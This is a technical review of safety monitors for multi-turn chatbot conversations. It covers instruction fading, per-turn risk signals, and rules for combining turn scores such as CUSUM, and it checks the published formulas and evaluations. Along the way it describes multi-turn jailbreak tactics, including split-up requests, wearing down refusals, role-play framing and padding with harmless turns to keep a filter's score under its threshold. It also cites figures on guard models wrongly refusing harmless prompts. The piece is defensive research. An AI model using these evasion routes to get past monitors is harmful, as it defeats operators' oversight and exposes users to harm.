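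The best evidence for fading comes from the dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. As the dialogues went on, the models played their characters less convincingly, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved toward those of the same models without a character. The effect was stronger when the user asked for practical help. All the dialogues fitted within the amount of text the models can process, so the instruction to play a character was still in that text but had less effect.

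In this study, the instruction to play a character had made the models less safe, so they became safer as it faded. The experiment didn't test how long an explicit safety rule lasts, but an operator's rule against recommending doses to patients might fade in the same way, and the assistant would then become more dangerous. Refusals that the model learned in training could remain after the rule fades, because they don't depend on text at the start of the conversation.

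The remaining explanation is that safety training mostly uses short examples. Salmani and Lewis argue that most of it relies on single harmful prompts and feedback on isolated replies, which leaves the model poorly prepared for long conversations. Such conversations are scarce in ordinary use. The dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

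This explanation is plausible but has the least direct evidence. Salmani and Lewis tested finished models and did not train their own. To check it, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on short safety examples and one on long ones, and compare them at the same point in a conversation. If OpenAI's later figure for GPT-5 is right, further training may have helped, but it doesn't show whether longer examples were the reason.

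The explanations also suggest different remedies. If earlier replies cause the decline, removing the bad ones from the history should help. If the operator's instructions lose influence, repeating them should help. If short training examples are the cause, both remedies may be insufficient without retraining.

### A small test of periodic grounding

In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested something close to repeated instructions for conversations in which unsupported beliefs accumulate over several turns. Their main remedy was periodic grounding, which means intervening at intervals to bring the assistant back to what the evidence supports.

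The pilot ran 27 conversations of 12 turns each, one for each of nine invented users under each of three policies. One policy was periodic grounding, another gave the assistant a safety-minded role once, and the control had no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the assistant confirmed unsupported beliefs. The researchers had removed the added instructions from the transcripts to hide the policy from the judges.

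With periodic grounding, the average confirmation score was 0.55 points lower than in the control, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.73. The reported p-value of 0.0078 corresponds to four of the 512 possible combinations of rises and falls across nine pairs. If the test was on the average difference, the score must have fallen for eight personas and stayed level or risen slightly for the ninth.

A study this small can show that an intervention changes the judges' scores on these nine scripts, but not that it protects real people. The change in scores is a good reason to run a larger study. The interval reflects the variation among the nine personas, but not the chance that the judges share a bias or that real users behave differently. Liu and colleagues also say that the results don't demonstrate clinical benefit or readiness for use.

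The assistant's wording may also have given the judges clues about the policy. A simple test identified the policy from that wording in 15 of 27 cases (55.6%), compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. If grounded replies have a recognisable sober tone, the judges may have scored them lower partly for that tone.

A single score for a whole conversation also doesn't show whether the assistant got worse from turn to turn. The pilot's title refers to degradation that depends on history, but the scores would be the same if the control assistant had confirmed the beliefs equally readily throughout.

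The more useful result is perhaps that periodic grounding scored only 0.03 points lower than the single instruction at the start, with an interval from 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher. Repetition therefore added little or nothing that the judges could detect in these conversations. Twelve turns may be too few for an early instruction to fade, since the characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded over more than a hundred rounds. This pilot gives operators with short sessions no reason to prefer repeated grounding to a single good instruction. For long sessions, the same three policies would need testing at fifty or a hundred turns, with human judges and a score for every turn.

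## Choosing what to measure at each turn

Deliberate steering and unintended drift show different signs, so a session monitor usually needs more than one measurement per turn. The table lists five candidate measurements, each with an invented example of a harmless conversation that it could wrongly flag as risky.

| Measurement | What it catches best | Harmless conversation that raises it |
|---|---|---|
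| Risk classifier on the user's message | Open requests for forbidden help | A nurse asks which doses of a drug are fatal |
| Risk classifier on the reply | Harmful detail that the assistant gives | A security trainer gets a realistic example of a scam email |
| Distance from the opening topic | Routine help that turns into something else | A user plans a holiday, then asks about a tax form |
| Sensitive information disclosed so far | Facts that a user collects piece by piece | A new manager asks about each member of the team |
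| Trend in refusals | A user who wears the assistant down | The assistant wrongly refuses one question, then answers the next five |

### Classifiers on the message and the reply

The easiest measurement to add is an existing guardrail model's score for the user's message. The main difficulty is that subject matter doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes one such model, points out that categories such as violence, self-harm and cyber abuse all contain legitimate questions.

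A small error rate per message can become a large one over a session. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 1.37% of 805 ordinary instructions and 2.20% of 1,000 harmless prompts from a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. If errors were independent, a ten-turn session would have a 13% chance of at least one false flag at the lower rate and a 20% chance at the higher. The real figures are probably lower because one user's unusual messages tend to cluster, but a high score on a single message is still weak evidence that the whole session is risky.

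A classifier on the reply judges what the assistant gave the user, but it can miss harm if it sees only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings" or answer in riddles that made sense only next to the question. The Anthropic researchers therefore replaced separate message and reply classifiers with a single classifier that judges each reply in the context of the conversation. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 to the newer one.

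The rate fell by half, but at the old rate testers would have found only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding two could be luck. The new classifier also made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run. A later version with cheap initial screening cut the cost sharply and flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, although it covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most operators have to cover a much wider range of harm, so they will probably see more false alarms.

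An operator who can run only one classifier should probably choose one that evaluates each reply in context. That classifier may still rate each reply acceptable while the session as a whole becomes dangerous. Mishra and colleagues propose three signals meant to detect this.

### Distance from the opening topic

The first signal measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. A sentence encoder, which is a small language model, converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor makes one embedding, $e_0$, from the user's stated aim at the start and another, $e_t$, from a summary of the conversation at turn $t$. The drift is

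$$S_1(t) = 1 - \frac{e_0 \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_0 \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Drift therefore ranges from 0 to 2, and the monitor halves it before combining it with other signals.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If $e_0 = (1, 0)$ and $e_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, both have length 1 and their similarity is 0.6. The drift is 0.4, or 0.2 after halving. If the user then changes to an unrelated subject with the embedding $(0, 1)$, the similarity is 0 and the halved drift is 0.5.

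In practice, unrelated subjects also score roughly half. *SAHOO* (2026), which uses the same halved distance to compare a model's successive outputs, notes that random embeddings usually have a similarity near zero. A user who moves from cookery to tax law would therefore score about the same as one who moves from cookery to explosives. The measure shows how far the conversation is from its opening topic, but not whether the new topic is dangerous.

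Ordinary users often change the subject. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that 40.4% of all user messages in a collection of real chats were new requests, or 55% excluding opening messages. Some of these requests, such as a second translation into the same dialect, stayed close to the previous subject, so not all would register as drift.

The opening message is also an incomplete record of what the user wants. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used simple word patterns to find requirements such as a budget, a location or a request for evidence. Among conversations with at least five user messages and at least one requirement, the first message included every type of requirement found in the conversation in only 15.7% of a commercial collection and 12.2% of a public one. A user who mentions a budget at the third turn has usually not changed their aim, but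 the embedding will still move.

The monitor should also record drift in the user's messages separately from drift in the model's replies. In the spoken conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), users moved further from the initial context than the model did, so drift in their messages probably contains more ordinary variation.

Mishra and colleagues don't let drift trigger an intervention by itself. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related measure, the distance between a reply and a reference reply in the chatbot's intended style. A reply far from the reference is reviewed further instead of blocked, because legitimate replies also vary.

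### Sensitive information disclosed so far

The second signal comes from the assistant's replies. The monitor lists each person, organisation or place that the assistant has mentioned and the attributes it has disclosed about them. Each attribute has a weight of 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The disclosure index is

$$S_2(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}$$

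Here $w_k$ is the total weight of the attributes the assistant has disclosed so far about entity $k$, and $w_k^{\max}$ is what that weight would be if the assistant disclosed them all. The coverage $a_k$ is the share of the entity's attributes that the assistant has disclosed. Squaring $a_k$ makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts.

For the office assistant, suppose the operator lists six attributes for each employee: name (public), team and office (internal), working days and phone number (confidential), and usual leaving time (restricted). Their weights add up to 1.

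| Turn | New facts | Weight so far | Coverage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name, team | 0.15 | 2/6 | 0.017 |
| 2 | Office | 0.25 | 3/6 | 0.063 |
| 3 | Working days | 0.45 | 4/6 | 0.200 |
| 4 | Leaving time | 0.80 | 5/6 | 0.556 |

The first two answers barely raise the index, while the fourth nearly triples it. The monitor should behave this way, but whether it does depends on how the operator divides up the attributes. The paper's sample list of attributes for a person has a single entry for "schedule". With that list, the leaving time would add nothing to the index once the assistant had disclosed the working days.

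The denominator causes another problem. If the assistant names a second employee, the maximum weight doubles and the index falls from 0.556 to 0.278, even though the assistant has disclosed more. A user could lower the score by asking about several people. Mishra and colleagues' claim that the index never falls as long as every turn discloses something new holds only if the list of entities is fixed in advance. Using the highest score for any one person would avoid the problem.

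The weights have little outside support. Mishra and colleagues say their four tiers mirror the confidentiality levels in a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. But *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) takes its categories from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, which has three levels: low, moderate and high. The four weights are best treated as a starting point, and Mishra and colleagues recommend checking how results change when the weights vary by 50% either way.

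Mishra and colleagues tested a simpler version of the index, which used an off-the-shelf program to recognise names and estimated coverage roughly. An operator whose directory already labels each field by sensitivity could build a more accurate index, but the researchers haven't tested this.

### The trend in refusals

The third signal is meant to detect an assistant that is giving in. The monitor labels each of the last six replies 1 if it contains a refusal or hedge and 0 if it complies. It then fits a straight line through the labels by least squares and reverses the sign of the slope:

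$$S_3(t) = -\,\text{slope}(c_{t-5}, \ldots, c_t)$$

The paper first labels a compliant reply 1, then calls the same variable a refusal indicator. The formula works only if refusal is 1, because with compliance as 1, the signal would fall as the assistant began to comply.

Suppose the assistant refuses three times and then answers three times, giving the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Counting the turns from 1 to 6, their average is 3.5, and the squared distances from that average add up to 17.5. The slope is

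$$\frac{-2.5 - 1.5 - 0.5}{17.5} = -0.257$$

The signal is therefore 0.257, the highest value that six such labels can produce.

If an assistant refuses six times and then answers everything, the signal over the first five answers is 0.14, 0.23, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.14. It returns to zero at the sixth answer, when the user has succeeded completely, so the monitor has to store the peak. A user whose first question is wrongly refused and who then gets five ordinary answers scores 0.14, the same as a persistent attacker at the first success.

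Many conversations are too short for the calculation. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), two-turn exchanges make up over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of chats.

The signal also depends on recognising refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three ways to do this: searching for key phrases, using a trained classifier, or asking a general language model to judge. Mishra and colleagues searched for phrases. When they compared the results with Llama Guard 3 on 200 turns, the two agreed on only 11.5%, which is no better than chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.00).

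The comparison doesn't measure how well key phrases detect refusals, because Llama Guard was labelling unsafe content. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a guard model is the wrong tool for this, since a refusal is safe content and a guard model that works correctly labels it safe. A kappa of zero would also result if one of the two methods gave every turn the same label. The 11.5% does show that the methods aren't interchangeable.

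*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) has a better test, in which two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models. When a search for 31 phrases flagged a reply, it was a refusal 93.0% of the time, but the search missed 41 of the 94 refusals. Most of the missed refusals used indirect language. A trained classifier found 92.6% of refusals, and 87.0% of the replies it flagged were refusals, so it is better for tracking a trend. If an assistant moves from blunt refusals to indirect ones, a phrase search will wrongly show compliance rising.

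Some models decline without using a recognisable phrase, so phrase searches miss these refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or leaving out information. Phrase searches can also mistake a helpful reply for a refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and goes on to offer medical advice. A harmless health conversation that starts with sympathy and becomes more practical could therefore look like one in which the assistant refuses at first and then gives in.

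Even people disagree about whether some replies are refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the difficult cases included replies that asked for clarification and replies that stated a limitation and then gave partial help. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) settles such cases with written rules. For example, a reply counts as a refusal if it stays on the subject of a harmful request but leaves out the usable details.

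Partial answers have become more common because some models are now trained to give them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give general guidance when a full answer would be risky, where earlier models would either comply or refuse. A binary label can't capture a shift from partial help to usable detail, so a score from 0 to 1 for how much usable detail each reply contains would suit these models better.

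### The weighted sum and its results

Mishra and colleagues combine the three signals with default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20:

$$R(t) = 0.35\,\frac{S_1(t)}{2} + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\sigma(\kappa S_3(t))$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts the refusal trend to a value between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ sets how sensitive that value is to the trend. At the fourth turn of the office session, with a drift of 0.4 and no refusals, the three terms are 0.07, 0.25 and 0.10. Their total of 0.42 is just below the default warning level of 0.45.

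The 0.10 comes from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so every session with a flat refusal trend starts from 0.10. But the simulated harmless session that Mishra and colleagues present never goes above 0.09. The code behind that illustration must therefore differ from the published formula, so anyone who implements the formula should recalculate the warning level.

On 240 of the researchers' matched artificial sessions, the weighted sum reached an AUROC of 0.598, with a 95% interval from 0.527 to 0.667. With a threshold chosen for 90% recall, it flagged two thirds of the harmless sessions. The table shows the AUROC for each type of risk and the results when they left out a signal.

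| Type of risk | All three signals | Without drift | Without disclosure index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-up requests | 0.985 | 0.909 | 0.992 |
| Worn-down refusals | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Collected personal facts | 0.159 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| All sessions | 0.598 | 0.672 | 0.629 |

The sum works very well on split-up requests and worn-down refusals, but on collected personal facts it scores the harmless session above the harmful one in about 84% of pairs (a score of 0.159). Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the famous names in the harmless sessions.

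The paper's figures suggest that drift lowered the AUROC more than famous names did. Removing drift raised the AUROC to 0.678, while removing the disclosure index lowered it to zero. One possible reason is that a user collecting facts about one person stays on the subject, whereas a conversation about Marie Curie moves between her childhood, research and prizes. Famous names may still explain why the disclosure index scores no higher than 0.678.

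The perfect score on worn-down refusals isn't evidence that the refusal trend helps either, since leaving that signal out changed none of the results. But on a later version of the test, with reworded sessions and five types of risk, the default weights reached an AUROC of only 0.523. The best weights the researchers found reached 0.784, with a weight of 0.95 on the refusal trend and zero on drift. Weights that work on one collection of conversations evidently may not work on another.

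The default sum also ranked sessions the wrong way round on two types of risk added in the later version. In one, the user sets up a fictional character and then makes a harmful request within the role, which keeps the topic stable (0.268). In the other, the user hides a harmful request among long harmless messages (0.255).

Results on real conversations were even worse. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 human-written attacks with 132 ordinary chats, all with three user messages, and the weighted sum scored 0.083. When they compared the same attacks with 222 ordinary chats, the weighted sum scored 0.063, while drift alone scored 0.616. They attribute the first result to the variety of topics in ordinary chats, but drift's score in the second comparison shows that it can't be the only cause of the low scores. The disclosure index may also have reacted to names and places in the ordinary chats.

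An AUROC of 0.616 is still of little practical use. At 90% recall, drift alone would flag 64% of the ordinary chats. Topic change by itself is therefore poor evidence of danger, but it takes little compute to measure and can be used to decide when to run a better classifier. The signals may be more useful combined differently, since a small trained network that takes them among its inputs did much better on the same tests.

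Calculating the three signals also takes longer as the conversation grows. On an ordinary processor, it took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session and about 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn session, because the program reprocessed the whole conversation each time. Storing the earlier results would avoid most of this repeated work.

### The user's intention or the assistant's disclosures

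A designer has to decide whether to give more weight to what the user wants or to what the user has received. Classifiers on the user's message and measures of drift are used to infer what the user wants, while classifiers on the reply and the disclosure index measure what the user has received.

Intention is hard to infer from wording. Yuan and colleagues compare two requests for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one written in neutral engineering language and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Attackers can choose their wording, so they can easily lower their risk score if a monitor depends on it. Tannenbaum adds that when a user introduces a new requirement, a transcript can't show whether they changed their mind or wanted it from the start.

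OpenAI's alternative is to ask whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step instructions, troubleshooting or sensitive data. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts based on ChatGPT traffic. The version trained to judge its own output was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe as the other on openly malicious ones. This is only indirect evidence about monitors because the experiment concerned training an assistant. OpenAI was also testing its own method.

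There is more reason to measure disclosures over a whole session than in a single message, because disclosures add up and the user can't undo them by changing the subject or apologising. The monitor can score each draft reply before the user sees it, so that the alarm comes before the assistant gives the information away. In the office example, the monitor would calculate the index of 0.556 while the leaving time was still in the draft, and the assistant could then remove that detail.

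The user's stated aims still matter. Under OpenAI's policy, if a user has stated a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to provide even general information that it would normally give. A monitor should record such statements because they change how it should judge every later reply.

For a user in distress, the monitor has to score signs of distress in the user's messages and check whether the assistant's replies respond to them. Disclosures are the wrong measure here too, because the job applicant who writes that there is no point in applying anywhere has received nothing more sensitive than a cover letter.

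## Combining turn scores into a running session score

The monitor needs a rule for combining the turn scores so far into one session score. The choice of rule matters most when no single turn stands out. Suppose a session has seven turns with scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. A per-turn filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let every turn through. The table gives the session score after each turn under four rules.

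| Turn | Turn score | Maximum | Weighted average | Fading sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.07 | 2.74 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.30 | 4.04 |

The weighted average gives the latest turn twice the weight of the first. The fading sum keeps 80% of its previous value at each turn and adds the new score. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a statistical test for a change in a series of measurements.

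The columns use different scales, so a CUSUM of 4.04 isn't a more serious warning than a maximum of 0.45. A rule is useful if harmful sessions reach higher values than harmless ones and reach them early. The maximum does poorly by this standard because it would also give 0.45 to a session with one odd question and six requests for recipes.

### Why averages have a ceiling

In a session of $n$ turns, the weight of turn $i$ in the table is $w_i = 1 + (i-1)/(n-1)$, which rises from 1 to 2. After seven turns, the weights add up to 10.5 and the weighted scores to 3.21, so the weighted average is 0.31. That is lower than any of the last three turn scores, even though the session is getting steadily worse.

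No choice of weights can lift an average above the highest turn score. Let $m$ be that highest score and let the weights be zero or positive, with at least one above zero. Every $s_i$ is at most $m$, so

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \;\leq\; \frac{\sum_i w_i m}{\sum_i w_i} = m$$

If every turn stays below the filter's threshold, the average does too. Corll found this problem with nine handwritten attacks. In five of them, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, but the weighted average was between 0.3 and 0.5, below the alarm value of 0.7.

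An operator could get around the ceiling by setting a lower threshold for the average than for single turns. A threshold of 0.27 would catch the example at turn 6, but it would also flag any session whose opening message scored 0.27, because the average of one turn is that turn's score. An average also doesn't grow when moderate risk persists, so twenty turns at 0.30 score no higher than one.

### Peak plus accumulation

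Corll's replacement starts from the highest turn score and adds to it. Text patterns in several categories produce the turn scores. A message that tries to switch the assistant into another role gets 0.5, one that plants an instruction for later gets 0.4, and claims of authority and attempts to probe for a way around the rules get 0.3 each. A message that matches several categories gets their total, up to 1, and a message that matches none gets exactly 0. The session score is

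$$\text{score} = \min\big(1,\; p + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(c-1) + 0.2\,e + 0.7\,r\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest turn score, $m$ is the share of turns that match any pattern, and $c$ is the number of different categories matched (its term is zero if there are none). The flag $e$ is 1 if the trend detector has triggered, and $r$ is 1 if the retry counter has; each is 0 otherwise. The filter blocks the request when the score reaches 0.7.

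Corll works through three cases.

| Turn scores | Calculation | Session score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.45 × 1/4 | 0.41 | Allowed |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two categories) | 0.5 + 0.45 × 2/4 + 0.15 | 0.88 | Blocked |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (one category) | 0.5 + 0.45 × 4/4 | 0.95 | Blocked |

The weighted average of the last session would be 0.5, so the formula does detect a persistent attack that averaging misses.

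In Corll's evaluation, the filter caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). The false-alarm rate is the more informative figure because 10,000 of the harmless conversations were real chats from WildChat. Each of these had at least three user turns, and Corll excluded any with a turn marked as toxic. Many false alarms came from role-play and creative writing, for instance when a user told the assistant which character to play.

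The recall figure is weaker evidence. Corll made 579 of the 588 attacks by arranging suspicious sentences from a collection of single-turn attacks into conversations. These sentences belonged to four of the filter's own categories, so recall partly measures how well the patterns find the kind of sentence they were written for. The 90.8% also excludes the gradual attacks in innocent language, on which recall was 0%. The website of the firewall that includes the formula, Parapet's *Open-source LLM security*, presents the 90.8% and 1.20% without mentioning how the attacks were made.

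The factor of 0.45 on the share of matching turns also came from the test data. Corll tried values from 0.15 to 0.65 on the full set of conversations, chose one near the best balance of recall and precision, and held back no separate set for the final test. Recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8% when the factor went from 0.375 to 0.400. At 0.400, a conversation in which every turn matches a 0.3 category reaches exactly 0.7, so a group of composed attacks crossed the threshold at once. Real attacks would be less uniform, so the jump would probably be smoother.

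Corll attributes 39 of the 54 missed attacks to these weak categories and calculates their score as 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75. But 0.75 is above the threshold, so the filter would have blocked those attacks. More likely, the patterns failed to match at least one turn in each conversation. If three of four turns match, the score is 0.64.

That calculation points to a weakness in the formula, which is that the score rises with the share of turns that match, not the number. Four matching turns out of four give 0.95, the same as twenty out of twenty. The share is an average of ones and zeros, so it has the same kind of ceiling that Corll objects to in the weighted average. A user can stay under the threshold indefinitely by adding harmless turns. If two harmless messages precede every attempt to change the assistant's role, the share never exceeds one third and the score never exceeds 0.65, even after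 a hundred attempts. For the 0.3 categories, one harmless turn in eight is enough to stay under the threshold if it comes early.

The formula also depends on most turns scoring exactly zero. Pattern matching does score most turns zero, but a guardrail model usually gives even a recipe request a small positive score. Every turn then counts as a match and the session gets the full 0.45 from the start, so one turn at 0.25 is enough for a block. The seven-turn example would reach 0.85 at the third turn, when the trend detector triggers, although no turn had yet scored above 0.20. To use the formula with a guardrail model, an operator has to set another threshold for which scores count as a match.

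The retry bonus can cause a block without any suspicious content, because the bonus is 0.7 and the rule blocks at 0.7 or above. Corll describes the bonus as close to the threshold by itself, but it equals the threshold. An editor who pastes four slightly different drafts of the same letter could trigger the counter and be blocked.

### Fading sums

A fading sum, also called a decaying sum, needs neither a share of matching turns nor scores of exactly zero. After turn $t$ its value is

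$$D_t = \lambda D_{t-1} + s_t, \qquad D_0 = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the previous value that the sum keeps. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the example's fourth turn gives 0.8 × 0.384 + 0.30 = 0.61. A score loses about half of its influence after three further turns.

If every turn has the same score $s$, the sum climbs toward $s/(1-\lambda)$, which is $5s$ here. An alarm at 1.0 therefore corresponds to a turn score of 0.20 kept up for a long time. Dividing the sum by 5 gives an exponential moving average, which would be 0.26 at the seventh turn and can't exceed the highest turn score either. The fading sum still has an advantage over the weighted average because it starts at zero. An opening message that scores 0.45 brings the sum to only 0.45, less than half of the alarm value, so a single odd turn early in the session does little harm.

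*DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, predicts the result of each action an agent proposes and gives it two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. It smooths only the second score, which is noisy because it is designed to react to weak early signs. The smoothing combines an exponential moving average, which captures weak evidence that persists, with a plain average of the most recent scores, which preserves short bursts of risk. A chat monitor should also leave scores for immediate danger unsmoothed. Otherwise, if a user openly asks for help with a crime at turn 12, the eleven harmless turns before it would lower the score.

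### Deriving CUSUM

Fading sums are a reasonable ad hoc method, whereas CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, follows from a statistical model of the problem. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) sets out the usual assumptions that the observations are independent and that their probability density changes from $f_0$ to $f_1$ at an unknown moment. In a chat, $f_0$ would describe harmless turns and $f_1$ would describe turns after the drift has begun.

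For an observation $x_i$, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$z_i = \log \frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

It is positive if the observation is more typical of drift and negative if it is more typical of a harmless session. Because the observations are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. If the monitor knew that the drift had begun at turn $k$, the evidence for it after turn $n$ would be $z_k + \dots + z_n$. It doesn't know $k$, so it uses the starting turn that makes the evidence strongest:

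$$W_n = \max_{1 \leq k \leq n} \sum_{i=k}^{n} z_i$$

The best starting turn is either the current one, which gives $z_n$, or an earlier one, which gives $W_{n-1} + z_n$. So $W_n = z_n + \max(0, W_{n-1})$. A negative value never triggers an alarm, and the monitor can store zero in its place:

$$G_n = \max(0,\; G_{n-1} + z_n), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives both forms, which raise the alarm at the same turn for any alarm value above zero. The second needs only one stored number per session. Resetting the score to zero whenever it would go negative prevents a long harmless opening from offsetting risky turns later.

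Nobody knows the true densities for conversations, so a monitor has to put something else in place of $z_i$. A common choice is the log-odds of the turn score minus a fixed reference value $\kappa$:

$$z_i = \log\frac{s_i}{1 - s_i} - \kappa$$

In the table, $\kappa$ is −1.5, which corresponds to a turn score of 0.18. Turns that score above 0.18 raise the statistic, and turns that score below it lower the statistic. The first two turns of the example score below 0.18, so the statistic stays at zero. The third turn has log-odds of −1.39 and adds 0.11. The fourth adds 0.65, and the next three add 0.88, 1.09 and 1.30, which brings the total to 2.74 at turn 6 and 4.04 at turn 7.

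Log-odds magnify differences between scores near 0 or 1. One turn that scores 0.95 adds 4.44, more than the example's total, so the rule still reacts to a single blatant request, but also to a single large error by an overconfident classifier.

### Where the reference value belongs

The reference value has to lie above the average log-odds of harmless turns. To see why, suppose that the turn score is a well-calibrated probability that the turn belongs to a drifting session, from a classifier trained on data in which a share $\pi$ of the turns did. Bayes' rule then says

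$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For such a classifier, subtracting the log-odds of $\pi$ gives the true log-likelihood ratio. A reference value of −1.5 is right if about 18% of the training turns came from drifting sessions.

On harmless turns, the log-likelihood ratio has a negative average unless $f_1$ and $f_0$ are identical. This is because the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, and the average of $f_1/f_0$ over harmless turns is at most 1, whose logarithm is 0. The average harmless log-odds therefore lies below $\kappa$, and by the same argument the average in drifting sessions lies above it. Because the harmless average is below $\kappa$, the statistic tends to fall back to zero in ordinary conversations.

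In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use CUSUM to detect multi-turn jailbreaks and set the reference value $\kappa$ to the average log-odds in harmless conversations. They say that the log-odds then stay close to $\kappa$ and the statistic stays near zero, but that would be true only if harmless scores barely varied. With $\kappa$ at the average, harmless turns push the statistic up as strongly as down. Because the statistic can't go below zero, it tends to rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of turns, and it will eventually cross any alarm value.

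The table shows the size of the effect in an idealised case, where the log-odds are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm value is 4.

| Reference value | Average turns to a false alarm | Harmless 5-turn sessions flagged | Harmless 50-turn sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the harmless average | 27 | about 5% | about 87% |
| Half a standard deviation above it | about 340 | under 1% | about 13% |

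Real scores are neither normally distributed nor independent, so the percentages won't carry over to a real monitor. But a reference value at the average harmless score should still be tolerable in short conversations and very bad in long ones.

Yan and colleagues' tests were unlikely to expose the problem, because the conversations in their main dataset averaged around five turns. They don't report the values they used for $\kappa$ or the alarm. Their list of symbols calls $\kappa$ a tolerance, which would suit a value set some way above the average, so their program may differ from the definition in the text. Anyone who builds a monitor from the paper should choose a higher reference value and test it on long harmless sessions.

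### The rest of SafeDream

To score a turn, SafeDream runs the conversation so far through Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, before the assistant replies, and reads the activity of one of the model's middle layers. It measures this activity along five directions associated with refusal and safety, and a small trained component adds 64 further features. A classifier converts these measurements and features into a risk score between 0 and 1, which SafeDream feeds into the CUSUM.

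When the CUSUM is just below the alarm value, SafeDream simulates how the conversation might continue. A second small model predicts how the 69 numbers would change after the next user message. SafeDream runs eight three-turn simulations with messages from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless chats. If the CUSUM ends much higher after the attacks than after the harmless messages, SafeDream raises the alarm early. This is because attack messages should affect a session more strongly if it is already close to unsafe.

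Yan and colleagues measured how many turns the alarm came before the assistant's first harmful reply. They call this the lead, and it averaged 1.11 turns on their main dataset and 1.20 and 1.06 on two others. The false positive rates were 7.9%, 6.6% and 8.0%. On average, five ordinary guardrails gave the alarm after the harmful reply. TARS, the best of three methods that retrain the assistant, had a lead of 0.38 turns on the main dataset and a lower false positive rate, at 5.9%.

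The comparison with the guardrails favours SafeDream because the researchers trained it on conversations from the same datasets, but used the guardrails as published and had them judge each turn in isolation. The lead also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. In the main results, at least two of three automatic judges had to call the reply harmful. When one judge was enough, SafeDream's alarm came 1.53 turns too late on average, but still earlier than the alternatives.

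The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the test on the main dataset.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate | Lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without imagined continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
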